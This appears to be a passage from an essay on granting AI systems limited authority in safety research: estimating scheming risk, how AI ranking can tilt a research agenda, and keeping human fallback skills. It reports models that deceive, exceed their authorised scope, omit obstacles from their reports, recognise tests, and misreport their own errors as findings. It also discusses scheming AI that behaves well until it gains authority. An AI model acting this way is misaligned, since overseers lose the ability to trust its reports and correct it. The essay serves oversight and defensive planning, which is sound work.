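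Longer tasks can cause new problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company saw kinds of failure its earlier tests had missed, and paused access. It built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. Giving only a few people access let the company learn from the failures before many people relied on the model.

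An average score can hide this kind of change. When the topic changed in Weber and Taneja's pilot, the AI's mean quality score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930. But its score for actionability, which measured whether an answer gave a clear and realistic next step, was 0.770. A safety team that tracked only overall agreement could miss a sharp decline on one kind of anomaly.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on an OpenAI safety report, says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges to become harder over time, so if a newer model only matches the old scores, that is a sign of losing ground.

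Random audits of real work are less vulnerable to this, because the auditors pick which closures to check after the AI has made them, so the AI can't tell at the time which ones they will pick. But no audit can expose a scheming AI that is behaving well only until it gets more authority.

### Ten studies that share a flaw

A developer considering a much wider grant of authority, such as letting the AI interpret the evidence about a new model, has to estimate the chance that the AI is scheming. One study is unlikely to settle this, so the developer will have to combine several. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, the risk could be much higher than the developer would infer from the number of papers.

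They don't put numbers on this, but a hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that before seeing any studies, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is scheming. Each study is certain to be favourable if the AI isn't scheming and 50% likely to be favourable if it is. If the studies are independent, a scheming AI would get ten favourable results with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the AI is scheming after ten favourable studies:

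(0.2 × 0.5¹⁰) / (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.02%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw that would make all ten favourable regardless of what the AI is like. A scheming AI would then get ten favourable results with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 10.1%. The chance that the AI is scheming becomes

(0.2 × 0.101) / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%

The risk is about a hundred times higher, although the developer has the same ten results. Ten more studies with the same possible flaw would barely reduce it, from 2.46% to 2.44%. One study that can't have the flaw would roughly halve it, to 1.2%, and seven would bring it back to about 0.02%, if they were independent of one another. Before running an eleventh study, the developer should ask what flaw the first ten could share and look for a method that avoids it.

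This is hard to do thoroughly. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the AI agents producing the research share training and weights, the people reviewing it share biases, and the studies share methods and concepts. Some of these connections are obvious, such as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's internal workings. Others link a whole group of papers even though no two of them seem related. A connection can also appear suddenly when a new model gains an ability that several papers had assumed it lacked.

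The developer could make the evidence easier to combine by relying on a few key papers, as long as people choose them. It could also commission some studies from outside researchers who use different methods and a different company's models.

The 10% chance of a shared flaw in the example is a guess about something difficult to measure. If the chance were 1%, the risk of scheming would be about 0.3%. Whether either risk is acceptable depends on what authority the AI is given. A developer might accept a 2.5% risk for an AI that closes cases people can reopen, but the same risk would be far too high for an AI that decides whether its successor is safe.

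### Choosing the weaker model

All this evidence takes months to collect, and the developer may have trained a stronger model by then. The developer could be tempted to wait and give the authority to that model instead. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt advises deferring to an AI only slightly more capable than the job requires, which is a reason not to wait. He is writing about full deference, and he thinks AIs roughly as capable as the best human experts would probably be enough for that.

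Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to pose a lower risk of scheming. They are also easier to oversee, which he expects to help in training them to make a real effort on work that is hard to check. He suspects that once an AI is slightly above the minimum capability needed for deference, more capability makes safe deference harder, though he isn't certain. A weaker AI would also do less damage if someone stole or misused it. If it turned out to be scheming, people would have a somewhat better chance of recovering, but he doesn't consider that chance promising.

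Greenblatt mostly dismisses the argument that a stronger AI is preferable because it would get more done. Even AIs at the level of top experts might run more than 30 times faster than people, and if people need months to prepare a safe handover, it matters little whether the AIs then work 20 or 500 times faster. The first AIs could also study whether to hand over to a stronger successor, with far more working time than people have.

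He also warns against delaying the handover while capabilities keep growing. Developers may delay because handing over intuitively sounds scarier than building a more powerful AI, and they may use safety as an excuse to keep scaling up. He worries that a developer that keeps building stronger AIs but neglects to prepare for the handover may have to defer to a more dangerous system, with not much more evidence that it is safe.

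Greenblatt accepts that nobody knows exactly where the minimum lies, and that an AI good enough to take over safety research may already be dangerously superhuman at other things. Greenblatt also accepts that it might be worth using stronger models for safety work under human supervision while handing authority to a weaker one.

Staged deference makes the argument easier to apply, because each task has its own minimum standard. If version 3 of an AI sorts anomalies well enough, the developer can leave it in that job when version 4 arrives and keep accumulating audits of its work. But a weaker model may make more honest mistakes, so the developer still has to show that it is good enough.

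Greenblatt would defer once his best guess was that deferring was better than the alternatives, and he admits that, as time runs out, this might eventually mean deferring when it is extremely risky. Under that standard, a developer could widen a grant even though the AI had failed a fixed error threshold. If the signatories do this, they should record the failure and explain why waiting would be worse. Otherwise, people may treat the lower standard as normal when the grant comes up for renewal.

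### A model that failed its safety tests

CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. This shows a developer acting on poor safety test results, though the decision was about releasing a product rather than giving an AI more authority.

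OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve its newest model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back for instructions. Jain also said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised scope and one of reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

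Both failures would matter when deciding whether to give an AI more authority. An AI that goes beyond its authorised scope may make decisions that nobody authorised it to make, and an AI that misreports its actions makes the record people use to judge it unreliable. OpenAI had previously described the model as state of the art in software engineering, science and several other kinds of work, so a developer that looked only at skill would probably have given it more authority. The predecessor's record would not have revealed the problem either.

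Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next models it released. As Mowshowitz recounts, these models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI therefore can't have required a new model to do at least as well as GPT-6 Astra on every measure. Someone at the company had to judge how much decline was acceptable, and the company earns money from releases. Setting the limits before seeing the results would leave less room for that financial interest to influence the judgment.

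That judgment matters more now, because GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A developer might well want to give such a model more authority over research inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. A developer that grants authority to a model should connect its decisions about all three. If a model fails its release tests because it misreports what it has done, it should not take over sorting anomalies either, even if no customer will ever use it.

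## How narrow answers come to set the research agenda

Under the anomaly grant, the AI decides which anomalies reach researchers but has no say in what the safety team tests. Researchers get many of their ideas from the anomalies they read, so an AI that people trust only with small questions can change the direction of research without exceeding its grant, even if nobody intends it.

### From sorted cases to research plans

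Suppose the tests produce 100 anomalies a month in which a model stops halfway through a task, and another 100 in which it edits a file it had no reason to touch. The AI sends human reviewers 13 of the file edits and 10 of the early stops, a difference nobody would find odd. After a year, the reviewers have read 156 cases of file edits and 120 of early stops, and a researcher looking for a project is somewhat more likely to think of file edits.

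The developer might then ask the AI to list possible projects for the next quarter. A person still chooses, but only from that list, and usually nobody knows what the AI left out. Companies have a growing reason to ask for such lists. Anthropic reports that employees working with its most capable models now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Somebody has to narrow these down, and an AI can do it in minutes.

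Once a project starts, the team needs a measure of progress. So far, people have mostly supplied that measure, as they did in Anthropic's study of weak supervisors. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own measures eventually, and think these will be more likely than human ones to contain flaws that are hard to spot. All later research that optimises against a flawed measure inherits the flaw.

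For example, an AI might propose measuring a model's honesty by the share of its statements that are false. A model can do well on this measure by saying very little. Researchers try twelve training methods and keep the three with the best scores, all of which make the model evasive. The next year's projects refine those three. A method that trains the model to volunteer what it knows, at the risk of an occasional mistake, scores worse and loses its funding. Rechecking the experiments wouldn't reveal the problem, because the scores are correct by the agreed measure.

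Measures also affect which problems a team works on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The study deliberately covered failures that public benchmarks already measure, and left out problems such as supervising work that people can't easily judge. If AI makes only the measurable research much cheaper, a team that funds whatever shows the most progress per dollar will do more of it, even if no AI recommends the change.

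People then learn about the results through summaries. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the summary might well have funded a project to explain the failures.

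The AI's earlier choices then affect the evidence it uses to make later ones. The direction that got more projects last year now has more results, better tools and more trained staff, so it looks more promising when the AI draws up the next list.

### A small tilt over six rounds

A hypothetical programme of 100 projects, split evenly between directions A and B, shows how quickly this can compound. At each review, the AI's rankings lead people to keep 52% of the A projects and 40% of the B projects, so an A project is 1.3 times as likely to survive. The team then refills the programme to 100 with follow-ups, in proportion to the survivors. After the first review, 26 A projects and 20 B projects survive, so A gets 26/46 of the refilled programme, or 57%.

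Each round multiplies the ratio of A to B by 1.3. After k rounds,

A's share = 1.3ᵏ / (1.3ᵏ + 1)

| Rounds | A's share of the programme |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 6 | 83% |
| 12 | 96% |

With quarterly reviews, A reaches 83% in a year and a half. A could reach that level faster, because an idea can go through several selections before anyone funds it. The AI may choose the anomaly that suggests the idea, put the idea on a list and later summarise the pilot study.

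An audit of a single round will probably miss the tilt. If an auditor rechecks 20 decisions from each direction, she will find on average about ten surviving A projects and eight surviving B projects, a difference that chance often produces. A standard test at the 5% level would detect the tilt only about 12% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, she would need about 270 decisions from each direction, and the programme starts with only 50. Even if she pooled her samples from all six rounds, she would miss the tilt about half the time.

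Anyone can see the cumulative change by counting 83 projects where there used to be 50, but knowing whether the change is a mistake is much harder. If A is the better direction, a well-run programme should move towards it and would produce the same numbers. People need an independent reason to think A is better, and they may not have one if the AI proposed the measures and wrote the summaries.

### Controlling the agenda without a vote

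Political scientists have long studied how someone without a vote can decide the result by choosing what others vote on. Suppose three research leads rank three possible priorities for next year.

| Lead | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Honesty | Monitoring | Robustness |
| Evaluations | Monitoring | Robustness | Honesty |
| Training | Robustness | Honesty | Monitoring |

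Two of the three leads prefer honesty to monitoring, two prefer monitoring to robustness, and two prefer robustness to honesty, so an AI that only sets the order of the votes determines which priority wins. If they vote on honesty against monitoring first, honesty wins and then loses to robustness. If they start with monitoring against robustness, honesty wins in the end, and if they start with robustness against honesty, monitoring does.

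The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a much more general result in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1976). When options differ in two or more respects, such as budget and subject, usually no option can survive a majority vote against every alternative. Someone who controls the order of votes can then lead the majority from any starting point to any other option, even one that every voter likes less than the starting point. The result assumes that voters always choose the option they prefer in each pair.

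An agenda setter can also gain power by offering only one option. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models officials who put a single spending proposal to voters, with a fixed fallback if the voters reject it. Suppose a head of research wants 40% of her staff to work on honesty, only 10% do so now, and an AI drafts one plan for her to accept or reject. If she judges plans by their distance from 40%, she will accept anything up to 70%, because 70% is no further from her ideal than the current 10%. If 30% of her staff already worked on honesty, she would accept at most 50%. The drafter therefore has more power when the fallback is worse for her. She can regain most of this power by asking for a second plan.

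An AI gains similar power when it summarises other people's opinions. Suppose three reviewers agree that the team should fund a project only if the problem matters and the method can work.

| Reviewer | Does the problem matter? | Can the method work? | Should the team fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mark | Yes | No | No |
| Priya | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

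The AI could accurately report that most reviewers think the problem matters and most think the method can work, which suggests funding the project. It could also accurately report that most reviewers would reject it. This conflict is called the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that better voting rules can't remove it entirely. No procedure that accepts every consistent set of opinions and treats all reviewers and all questions alike can guarantee a complete and consistent group judgment. If the team doesn't decide beforehand which answers count, the AI writing the summary will.

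These results apply to research wherever an AI sets up a choice and people pick only from the options it gives them. The AI doesn't need to say anything false in any of the three cases, so checking its statements for accuracy offers no protection. The analogy is weaker on motive, because McKelvey's agenda setter knows how everyone will vote and aims for a particular result, whereas an honest AI with a slight preference acts more like the steady tilt of 1.3. A scheming AI, however, could use all three methods deliberately.

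The analogy also depends on who decides. A single head of research with consistent preferences can't be led through a cycle of choices as a committee can, but Romer and Rosenthal's model still applies to her directly. Unlike voters in a referendum, researchers can also add their own options, but only if they notice that something is missing.

### How well AI chooses research

A tilt towards better research would be welcome, so it matters how well AI chooses research goals. Anthropic compares Claude's progress to an employee's career. A junior employee fixes a bug someone else has described. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can now often work out the method when people supply the goal, but Anthropic still sees large gaps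 in its judgment about which goals to choose.

One of Anthropic's tests comes close to this last step. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher was about to take a detour, and had models suggest what to do next. A separate Claude model judged the suggestions, knowing how each session had turned out. In April 2026 it rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

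A team can't tell in advance which kind of moment it is in. If it always followed the model, it would do better than the researcher more often than not only if the researcher was taking a detour at more than 68% of such moments:

(0.50 − 0.20) / (0.64 − 0.20) ≈ 0.68

The test measures only how often the model is better, but a few very good suggestions might outweigh many slightly worse ones. It also concerns only the next step in an investigation that a person had already chosen.

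The strongest results for AI come from research on assigned problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and measures only the last two. In each of its eight tasks, the model designs experiments and a fixed coding agent runs them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each task, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

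The models' advantage may depend on having a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of the earlier Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The experts had worked with the rule, and with only four tasks the drop isn't statistically significant. Without the rule, the models built their own measures in almost every run, and the measures built by an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, often predicted the real score poorly. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar problem on a larger scale with measures that agents propose.

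The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A model that rarely repeats experiments in this way will recommend following up lucky results, and a research direction with many small experiments will produce more lucky results.

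Models aren't clearly less original than people on such tasks. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had labelled contained an invented component, and none of the experts' submissions did either. Inventing a method from scratch is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models tried to match the gains from a training technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Their best efforts reached 15% of those gains, after thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

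In November, Epoch AI tested six models on less tidy work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard the group expects of its employees on any of the tasks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is the most worrying result for agenda-setting because an AI ranking human and AI proposals would favour the AI ones.

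An AI left to choose freely may also keep proposing similar ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature in four fields up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. They measured diversity as the share of each proposal's content that did not appear in similar proposals. Human papers scored 84% to 88%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 13% to 19% when it chose freely, and 52% to 63% when it had an assigned topic and could see earlier proposals. The proposals also matched the human papers' ideas only 18% as often as those papers matched one another. Researchers don't always choose well, but in blind reviews, experts gave their lowest ratings to proposals unlike any human paper.

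These results make a better case for letting AI design experiments than for letting it choose the problems. A test in political science found the same split. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, and graders compared the proposals blind with condensed papers by a leading scholar, Jim Snyder. Almost all the 2026 models did better than Snyder's papers on research design, but most did worse on the value of the question. The human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were good, so it is unclear what a model would have to learn to propose better ones.

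### Keeping other directions alive

The developer could reserve part of the research budget for projects that people choose without AI. Suppose it reserves 20% in the worked example and always splits this equally between the two directions. A's share after six rounds is then about 68% instead of 83%, and it levels off near 71% instead of approaching 100%. This protection wastes money if B is worthless, because B still keeps about 29% of the programme in the long run. B keeps more than the 10% reserved for it because the reserved projects also lead to funded follow-ups in the part that the AI ranks.

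The reserve would be wasted on problems where AI already does well by a trusted measure. Chen and colleagues found that starting their agents with human ideas did not improve the results. The reserve should go to problems with no accepted benchmark. The people spending it should write their own list of problems before they see the AI's, or they may just fund the AI's second choices.

A team can also revive some rejected projects at random. The first round of the example rejects 54 of 100 projects, and the team could fund five of them anyway. If a fifth of the rejected projects would have done as well as a typical survivor, there is about a 67% chance that at least one of the five will. Over six rounds the team would revive 30 projects and could expect about six to do that well. Funding them costs little and provides evidence that audits of funded projects can't. The team needs a list of everything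 the AI turned down, including ideas it dropped before any person saw them, so the grant should require the AI to keep one.

Asking a rival model for a second opinion is probably less useful than it sounds. If two models take turns ranking the projects and the second has no tilt, A still reaches 69% after six rounds. If the second favours A by a factor of 1.2, A reaches 79%. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier studies that found AI-generated ideas to be very similar both within and across models, so a shared tilt is quite likely. People can still learn something from examining the projects the models disagree on.

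Periodic reviews of the whole programme can catch problems that audits of single decisions miss. Reviewers would compare the current mix of projects with the team's initial plan and ask why each abandoned direction ended. They should read some original results, because the AI chooses what to include in its summaries. The grant could also require a new human decision whenever one direction passes a set share of the programme. In the example, a 65% limit would trigger a review after the third round, when B still has 31 projects and people who know how to run them.

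Even a careful review may reach the wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues class steering a body of research, which includes judging whether it is broad enough, as a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. They suggest that an agent could periodically produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a much larger body of work, so that people have less to check. But this would also give an AI another opportunity to decide what people see. The reserved budget is a more dependable protection than review because it keeps some work going in the neglected direction even if every reviewer is wrong about it.

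### People's agendas drift too

Human researchers have also spent decades on the wrong questions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, despite a lack of evidence, to carry light waves. Hall and Myers' graders couldn't agree on what makes a good question. A critic could reasonably say that an AI with a tilt of 1.3 is no worse than an eminent professor with a favourite theory.

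This is a good objection to treating the human agenda as neutral, but people's preferences differ, which limits how far they push a programme in one direction. Suppose a different person runs each of the six rounds, and each is equally likely to favour A or B by a factor of 1.3. The chance that all six lean the same way is 1 in 32, or about 3%. One AI that runs all six rounds will lean the same way every time. Real researchers aren't fully independent, so their chance of all leaning the same way is higher than 3%, but a field with many groups still has some protection that a single model lacks.

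Physicists also had the time and experiments to correct their mistakes. Michelson and Morley's measurements in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to give up the aether. An AI-run alignment programme could go through six rounds of selection in months, with few safe tests to correct it.

A developer can measure how much variety it would lose by letting an AI rank research proposals. It could give the same 100 proposals to the AI several times and to several researchers working separately, then compare which ones they keep. If the researchers favour different directions while the AI favours the same one every time, the research programme will narrow once the AI does the ranking, even if its judgment is as good as any one researcher's.

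## Keeping people able to take the work back

A budget reserved for projects that people choose can keep a research direction going only while somebody still knows how to do the research. Similarly, a developer can take back work it has handed to an AI only while somebody still knows how to do that work. In the triage example, the developer can suspend the AI in a minute, but the tests will still produce 500 anomalies a month. Fallback capacity is what the developer needs to continue this work, or stop it safely, without the AI.

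### What a fallback needs

The developer needs people who can do the whole job. For an anomaly, that means finding the logs, rerunning the test and deciding what happened. It also needs people who can judge someone else's work. These may be different people, since a research lead can often spot a careless case file without remembering how to rerun the test.

The tools also have to work without the AI, because the model that a team no longer trusts may have written the team's log viewer and made every repair to it since. The records have to include the raw logs, the version of the test and a reason for each closure, so that someone who wasn't there can understand them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents regularly save their partial work in a standard format so that another agent can take over mid-task. People could also use the saved work if they can read the format.

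Somebody also needs the authority to take researchers off other projects and hold up a release. Without it, the fallback exists only on paper.

How much of this the developer needs depends on what it plans to do after withdrawing the AI. To continue at full speed, it needs enough people to replace the AI. To continue more slowly, it needs enough people to handle the urgent cases while the rest wait. Stopping takes few people, but they must know what depends on the work. To stop safely, the developer must also delay the release, and any training that relies on the test results, until people have dealt with the open cases. Otherwise, it would release the model with anomalies that nobody has checked.

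### The operator who no longer operates

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants where a computer ran the process and people took over when something went wrong. She pointed out that automation takes away the practice people need for taking over. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently if they rarely need it. After years of watching a screen, a once experienced operator may no longer have the skills to run the process. The operator is also likely to have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, which requires better than average skill.

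Bainbridge also noticed a problem that would take years to appear. The people monitoring the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and they relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. Staff turnover would cause the same problem in the triage team. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only about half of those who sorted anomalies before the AI arrived will remain after three years, and about a third after five. The team would lose skills this way even if nobody who stayed forgot anything.

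To take work back, people need knowledge of the current situation as well as skill. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Researchers taking over the anomalies would have to learn which tests are broken this month and which odd behaviours the team has already explained, which could take days.

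Her advice on stopping depends on the process. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. An aircraft in the air can't shut down, so someone or something has to stabilise it. If a process can fail within seconds, people are too slow to respond. She thinks nobody should build such a process if there is no reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Sorting anomalies before a release is more like the plant, while monitoring AI agents that are already at work is more like the aircraft, unless the developer can halt the agents as well.

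### Pilots, doctors and programmers

Researchers have tested Bainbridge's claims most directly on pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, despite rarely practising without the automation. They had more trouble with the thinking. When they had no flight computer, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant navigation error.

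Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When a heading indicator went wrong, 15 noticed and nine worked out the cause.

This pattern is worrying for a safety team, whose work is nearly all thinking. But the pilots had taken no earlier test, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost. The copilot also had instructions not to help, so a real crew might have done better. *Flying the Needles* describes a larger test, where 126 randomly selected pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse, and fleet type was the best predictor of performance. The pilots in both studies were following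 procedures with known right answers, and nobody has shown that judgment about research fades in the same way.

The best-known medical evidence comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced an AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days but not others, and the researchers compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

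Lost skill is only one possible explanation. The centres were busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies, up from 795, because Poland had suspended a screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. The patients were different too, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still fewer than they had found unaided before the centres had it. Lost skill doesn't easily explain that, since the AI was there to make up for it, so something else about those months may have lowered detection. The study didn't include centres without AI, which could have settled the matter. Even if deskilling caused the whole drop, noticing a polyp on a moving image is a different skill from interpreting a log over two hours.

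*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 programmers completed two short tasks with an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, against one) and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more.

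Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. Four participants who delegated everything to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. But participants chose how to use it, so the second group may have been better learners anyway. The session took about an hour and measured how well people learned something new, so it can't show whether an experienced researcher loses a skill she already has.

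Other trials have had mixed results. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews one in which high-school students did 48% better on practice problems with an AI tutor, then 17% worse on an exam without it. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable harm. In another trial, people who had used an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found an association between signs of AI-reliant practice and slower skill growth. It found no such association among programmers on the rosters of two elite competitions. Very able researchers may therefore lose less skill than most people, though the study was observational and the elite programmers may have used AI differently.

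The evidence that relying on AI harms people's skills is stronger for learners than for experts, so a developer should worry most about its newest staff. According to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), medical educators use the term "never-skilling" for the danger that trainees who rely on AI from the start never form the skill. Similarly, a researcher who joins the triage team after the AI has taken over may never learn to do the work without it.

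### Ten researchers and 500 cases

Suppose sorting a case from scratch takes two hours, while rereading one the AI has prepared takes 20 minutes. Sorting all 500 monthly cases from scratch would then take 1,000 hours. Ten researchers working 120 hours each could take over the whole job, with 200 hours to spare. They would do little else, since 120 hours is about three-quarters of a working month, but the triage would continue at full speed.

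| Cases a month | Hours needed | Researchers needed | Share that ten researchers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 8.3 | All |
| 600 | 1,200 | 10 | All, with nothing to spare |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 16.7 | 60% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 83.3 | 12% |

If the number of cases grows tenfold, the developer needs about 83 researchers. It can't find and train another 73 in the month after it stops trusting the AI, so its fallback must be to slow down or stop. Ten people could sort the 600 cases that matter most for the next release, but the other 4,400 would pile up every month. The backlog won't shrink unless the developer also runs fewer tests or delays whatever depends on them.

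The developer could lose the option of continuing at full speed and not notice. The AI sorts the 601st case as easily as the first, so nothing visible happens when the number of cases passes 600. Each new set of tests looks like a sensible addition, so the fallback can be lost without anyone deciding to give it up.

Lost skill lowers the limit. If researchers who are out of practice take three hours a case, ten of them can finish only 400 of the original 500, and the backlog grows by 100 a month. If four of the ten have never sorted a case by hand and can't help, the other six can finish only 360, even at the old speed. The developer should therefore calculate its capacity from how fast people work now, not how fast they worked before the AI arrived.

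### Keeping people in practice

Under the anomaly grant, people still handle the 100 cases outside its scope and about 40 that the AI sends on, which comes to 280 hours a month, or 14 cases per researcher. This gives them regular practice, but they no longer see ordinary anomalies from the coding and tool-use tests. After a year without seeing ordinary failures, a researcher will find it harder to recognise an unusual one. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who deal only with unusual cases lose the awareness they gained from routine work, and then handle the unusual cases badly.

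Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose giving people some tasks that the AI would otherwise do, purely to maintain their skills. The triage team could handle 20 randomly chosen routine cases a month, which would take 40 hours. These cases can also serve as audits if researchers don't see the AI's verdict first. People should do this work with the assistant switched off. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was removed.

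Reserving work for people takes little effort because the amount depends on how many people need practice. Ten researchers need about the same amount whether the AI sorts 500 cases or 5,000. But this keeps only ten people skilled, and the developer may need 83 to handle the full volume.

New staff need more than an occasional case. Tomašev and colleagues propose a task-routing system that tracks each junior employee's progress and assigns tasks slightly beyond their current ability, while the AI gradually reduces its support. In a safety team, a person should assign the tasks, because an AI that did so would influence who learns to check its work, and how well.

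In 2022, the US Federal Aviation Administration drafted guidelines suggesting more opportunities for manual flying, according to Werfelman (2022), in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*. It issued the final guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), that November. Pilots still face restrictive company policies, too much reliance on simulators, and the fear that monitoring software will flag their flying, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*. Researchers could have a similar fear, because someone who sorts a case by hand looks slow beside a colleague who uses the AI. Managers should therefore leave reserved cases out of any measure of productivity.

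A more demanding test is a drill in which the team sorts every new anomaly without the AI for one week. That week brings about 115 cases, or 230 hours of work, and the ten researchers have about 277 hours available, so they could also handle about 20 planted cases with known answers. Four drills a year would use about 1,080 hours, or 7.5% of the team's available time. The developer should switch off the distrusted model everywhere during a drill, including in the researchers' code editors. Otherwise, it won't discover which tools depend on the model.

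Medical evidence gives a rough guide to how often to hold drills. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skills in emergency airway management and defibrillation decline four to six months after training, and keyhole surgery skills after six to eight months. Skill at inserting a dialysis catheter lasts more than a year. Much of this evidence comes from novices, and nobody knows how quickly people lose skill at reading safety logs. Drills every three months would be a cautious start, and the developer could space them out if performance held up.

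Simulated practice can help with real work. *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes a small trial in which novices trained on a surgical simulator. Five months later they had got slightly worse on the simulator but still did better when operating on live pigs. But as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. In the 747 experiment, pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. A safety team should change the planted cases every time and let someone outside the team choose them.

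### Older models and limits on volume

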